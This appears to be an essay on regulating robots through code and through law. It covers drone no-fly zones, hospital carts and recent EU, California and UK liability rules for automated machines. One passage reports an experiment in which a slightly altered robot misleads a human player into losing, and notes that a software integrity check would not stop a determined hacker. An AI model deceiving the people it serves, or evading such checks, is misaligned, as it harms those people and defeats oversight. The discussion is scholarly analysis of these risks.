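*Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (Leenes and Lucivero, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of law involving robots. For a robotic hospital cart, the safety requirements that its maker must meet before selling it are laws on robots. If the cart keeps its medicine drawer locked until a nurse scans a prescription, it is enforcing a rule on the nurse, which is law by a robot. The instruction to stop within 1.5 metres of a patient is a law in the robot, because it constrains the cart's own movements.

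Leenes and Lucivero conclude that robots act independently enough that designers and regulators must find ways to make the robots' behaviour comply with legal norms, and that regulation by design is one way to do so. They develop the idea through automated cars. Their conclusion supports the direction of the 2009 proposal, but some of the norms they discuss are harder to write as code than traffic law. For example, they say a hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family. No sensor detects mourning, so a nurse would have to mark the room as closed.

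Strictly speaking, even a law written into a robot's software is addressed to people. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, point out that robots have no legal capacity, so regulation targets those who design, build or work with them. They also criticise a European Parliament report that treated Asimov's laws as instructions to designers, producers and operators on the grounds that the laws can't be turned into machine code. If the Parliament meant legal norms in general, its position can't last, because norms differ between countries and change over time. A car hard-coded to drive on the right could never enter Britain. A car that crosses borders needs a set of rules for each country, and somebody has to issue each set and keep it current.

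### The case against law enforced by code

Most objections to regulation by code come from cases in which a machine constrains a person. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword compares two kinds of barrier in a metro station. A passenger without a ticket can climb over a low barrier, but a barrier as high as a person leaves "no choice at all" (quoted in van den Berg, 2011, *Techno-elicitation*). Leenes and colleagues explain that, in his view, acting morally means doing the right thing for the right reason, and a person who cannot do wrong has lost the freedom to act morally. The high barrier also blocks a passenger who is running from an attacker.

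Normally a legislature enacts a law, officials apply it, and the courts have the last word on its meaning. In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that code merges these steps, because whoever writes the program also interprets the rule and determines how it will apply to every later case. Programmers can add branches for circumstances they foresee, but others will always arise, and a deliberately vague term such as "reasonable" copes with those better. Automated decisions also move officials' discretion to the system's developer, according to *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation* (2019), slides from COHUBICOL, a research project that Hildebrandt leads.

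The developer usually has no mandate to make law. Leenes and colleagues give the example of DVD players. The film industry divided the world into regions and restricted players to discs from their own region, although no legislature had voted for such a rule. Leenes and colleagues expect similar private rules in robots. An insurance company that owns a care robot might program it to push its user towards a lifestyle the company approves of.

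People may also find it hard to discover what the rules are. A robot probably won't come with a list of everything it prevents, so its users will learn by trial and error. Once the robot enforces a rule automatically, they may forget that it is a rule and that somebody could change it. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, adds that people who never have to decide whether to obey may lose practice in moral judgement, including the judgement they need to criticise a bad law.

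Not all of these writers reject enforcement by code. Günther concedes that it would be hard to argue publicly against a chip that keeps a car to the speed limit or stops a drunk driver from starting the engine, and he treats the issue as a matter of degree. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) agree that law is changing but warn against exaggerating how new the change is.

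### Which objections apply to a machine

The objection about moral freedom does not apply to a robot's own conduct. Ződi and Bódig report Brownsword's view that when code removes a choice, people are no longer told what they ought to do, only what is possible. That is a loss for a citizen, but it is the purpose of a hospital cart's design. Günther similarly contrasts programs for machines with norms, which people have to understand and adopt, and are able to break. Hildebrandt also defines the subject as code that aims to influence human behaviour. On this point, a speed limit in a driverless taxi is easier to defend than the same limit in a car with a human driver. A taxi that always stops does not make pedestrians worse at moral judgement either.

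The same objection applies when a robot's rule restricts somebody nearby, as when a care robot will not open the front door at night. Leenes and colleagues note that a kill switch is a poor answer because it leaves the user with a robot that does nothing. They also describe a better approach, used in a smart home for a man with dementia. The system turned off the cooker or taps if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. Such an override suits a rule that mainly protects the person who would use it, but not the cart's 1.5-metre rule, because a nurse in a hurry would press the button and the patient on crutches would bear the risk.

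Machines can also face situations that justify breaking a rule. Listed exceptions and human supervisors do not solve this problem when the situation is unforeseen and there is no time to ask.

The complaint that programmers are not legislators applies fully to robots, and if anything more strongly. People who bought a DVD player could have bought something else, whereas a patient in a corridor did not choose the cart. Leenes and colleagues partly answer the complaint by arguing that rules from a democratic legislature keep their legitimacy when engineers put them into a robot. That works for a posted speed limit, but less well for a duty to keep a "safe distance", because the engineer has to turn the legislature's words into braking rates.

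A public authority could approve the software settings that affect the risk to outsiders, and companies could publish them. The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. If Waymo had needed approval before correcting its software, its cars might have gone on passing stopped school buses for weeks. It would make more sense for the authority to require approval only before a company loosens a safety rule, and to review tightened rules after they take effect.

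A robot's rules can also be hard to contest. Hildebrandt accepts that people can still challenge automated decisions in court as long as the system is under the rule of law, and expects a lot of litigation. This is a fair answer for injuries, since a court can ask whether the company behaved reasonably even if the robot's code doesn't mention reasonableness. But it doesn't help a wheelchair user who has to wait every morning because the cart stops in front of the lift. The delay is too small to sue over, and there is no official decision to appeal. The hospital would need to name someone to hear complaints, with the authority to change the cart's settings.

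People also need to be able to compare rules. Günther discusses proposals for personal speed limits, such as 51.2 miles per hour for a particular driver on a rainy afternoon, and objects that citizens would not know each other's limits. Driverless cars from different companies could similarly follow the same statute with different margins. A pedestrian cannot tell which car will leave more room, which is another reason to publish the margins.

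Hildebrandt's worry that code freezes the future applies only partly to robots. A robot can't adapt its rule to a new situation on the spot, but its maker can send a new rule to thousands of machines within days, much faster than most legislatures can amend a statute. That speed makes it more important to know who is allowed to change the rule.

### Drone no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, has tried enforcement both by code and by law. It introduced its no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas, warned the user when it was in or near one, and would not fly into one. DJI was also working with a mapping company to add temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. A drone had crashed into the stands at the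 2015 US Open tennis tournament.

DJI's block on flying in restricted zones was about as simple as a machine rule can be, since it needed only a position and a map. But most of the objections above applied to it as law. DJI chose to have the zones and drew its own map of them. An operator with the aviation authority's permission to fly in a restricted zone still had to have DJI's block unlocked.

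On 13 January 2025 DJI gave up most of this in the United States. Its apps now show the Federal Aviation Administration's data instead of the company's own, and the former restricted zones have become "enhanced warning zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone (DJI, 2025). The company said that this returned control to operators, who bear final responsibility. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* adds an argument from the company's policy chief, Adam Welsh, that Remote ID, a signal that lets authorities identify a drone in flight, gives them the tools to enforce the existing rules.

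The change addresses much of the criticism. A public body now defines the zones, a pilot with a good reason can enter one, and a court can decide whether the reason was good enough. But the system no longer blocks entry. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers a kilometre in 67 seconds, so it can reach a runway well before anyone has traced the pilot. A warning is enough for people who stray into a zone by mistake, who are probably the majority, but it doesn't stop a pilot who ignores it.

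Pilots were responsible under the old system too. Four days before the change, a small drone hit a plane that was dropping water on a wildfire in Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. Flying there was forbidden because of the fire. The drone's pilot pleaded guilty, and his lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing, which did not stop the drone. People who get used to a block may stop checking for themselves, which leaves them worse off when it fails.

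Since January 2024, European law has required new drones in the main consumer classes to offer "geo-awareness", which lets the pilot load current data on restricted zones and alerts the pilot when the drone may be about to breach one. The law does not require the drone to block entry, but a manufacturer may add a block if it does not make the flight less safe and the pilot is told when it operates. The pilot must respect the zones in either case. DJI changed its European system in stages, starting in January 2024 with Britain and countries such as Belgium, Germany and France, whose official maps met the technical standards. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025.

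DJI's American and European customers therefore see similar alerts, but EU law requires them on the company's new models, while American law doesn't require geofencing at all. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made drone models. That restricts what DJI can sell in the country, but it did not bring back the blocks.

All of this assumes that someone is flying the drone. An alert on a phone has no effect on a delivery drone that flies itself, unless a supervisor is watching and has time to act. The argument for returning control to the operator is also weaker, because the drone has no judgement to exercise. For autonomous drones, it seems best for the aviation authority to draw the map and the manufacturer to build in a block that enforces it. The authority would also issue permission for particular flights as data the drone can check, so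 that the rule and its exceptions come from the same public body.

### When somebody alters the rules

A software block on a robot's behavior lasts only until someone changes the software. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested such changes in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, using two small humanoid robots. One stood in for a person playing a guessing game. The other predicted where the player was heading and pointed out the right choice when the player was about to make the wrong one. After a very small change to how the program valued outcomes, the same robot ignored the player and went for the reward itself. After another such change, it misled the player into losing.

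To help the player, the robot had to predict what the player would do, and it could use the same predictions to do harm. The experiment was a simple game with a handful of runs, so it shows that such a reversal is possible and easy, but not how often it would happen outside a laboratory. It also supports the case for plain safety rules, because the cart's governor stores a distance and a speed and has no model of what patients want. Somebody who tampers with the governor can make the cart dangerous, but can't make it manipulate people.

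Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy in which a robot has to confirm its rules with a secure server and is disabled if the check fails. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. The check would still catch careless changes, such as a technician installing last year's version. They concluded that robots are tools, that people are responsible for how robots behave, and that preventing misuse takes legislation as well as engineering.

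### Who answers in law

Somebody other than the robot has to answer for it, because under current law robots cannot be legal persons, as Barfield and colleagues note. Whether this calls for new statutes is less obvious. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, observes that automated vehicles are gradually acquiring rules of their own in American states and the European Union, but asks whether the existing law could have coped. General liability law already covered a good deal. It had two awkward gaps, which were software that changes after a product is sold and traffic offences committed by a car without a driver. Four recent laws deal with one or both of them:

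| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Who answers for a faulty rule | Who answers for a missed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer, or whoever substantially modified the machine | The manufacturer, if it has reason to think the machine does not comply |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, even if it was not careless | The manufacturer if it never supplied the update, but generally not if the owner failed to install it |
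| California's notices of non-compliance | In use since 1 July 2026 | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if the car breaks a traffic law as a result |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Passed in 2024; main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | The company authorised to put the self-driving system on the road | That company, though an owner who ignores an update can lose insurance cover |

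The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, covers factory arms and most hospital carts, but not cars. It comes close to writing the 2009 condition into law. The manufacturer must set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the operator nor the machine, even while it is learning, may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour evolves through machine learning must stay within its defined task and space. An independent body must assess safety components that rely on such learning.

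The regulation also requires a machine to record interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not, and to keep a log of its safety software versions for five years after each upload. If a cart hits someone, investigators should therefore be able to find out whether the margin was 1.5 metres that day and when it last changed.

Suppose the hospital shortens the margin to half a metre. If the manufacturer offered that setting and assessed its risks, it remains responsible for the design, and the hospital is responsible, as an employer and care provider, for choosing the setting. If a hospital technician bypasses the manufacturer's limits and creates a new hazard that needs further protective measures, the hospital can take on the manufacturer's legal duties for the changed machine.

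The Machinery Regulation aims to keep unsafe machines off the market. Compensation for injured people falls under the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to carts that go on the market after that date, while earlier ones remain under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that the cart was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

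A patient would struggle to prove a defect in code that only the company can read. A court can therefore order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if the cart broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The general test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. This is a standard in the legal sense, so the court has to make the kind of open-textured judgment that engineers removed from the robot. It can find a margin of half a metre too short even if the cart applied it perfectly.

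Manufacturers used to be able to argue in their defence that a product was sound when they sold it. Under the directive, that defence fails if the manufacturer still controlled the software and did not supply an update needed for safety. If the manufacturer supplied the update but the hospital never installed it, the installation was outside the manufacturer's control, and the patient would probably have to claim against the hospital under national law.

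California's law deals with a narrower problem. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Since July 2026 officers have been able to issue a notice of non-compliance to the manufacturer when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. The company must forward the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on how the department responds. The department can restrict or suspend a company's permit, and its ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 suggests it is willing to. Such action is probably more useful than a fine when the fault is in shared software, because every car has the same fault. The notices still depend on an officer seeing the violation.

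Under Britain's act, a car can drive itself on the roads only after an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, has taken responsibility for the car continuing to drive safely and legally. A person sitting in the driver's seat is then immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If there is no such person, a licensed operator has duties as well. The authorities can order the company to correct a fault, fine it, or withdraw its authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. The government said in June 2025 that it would allow small taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 and bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

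The act requires safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is again a standard for the company rather than an instruction to the car. Engineers still have to turn it into distances and speeds, and the authorities can later decide that their numbers were not good enough.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The policy may exclude an owner's own injuries if the owner failed to install an update that he knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer still pays a pedestrian hit by the same car, and may be able to recover that money from the owner.
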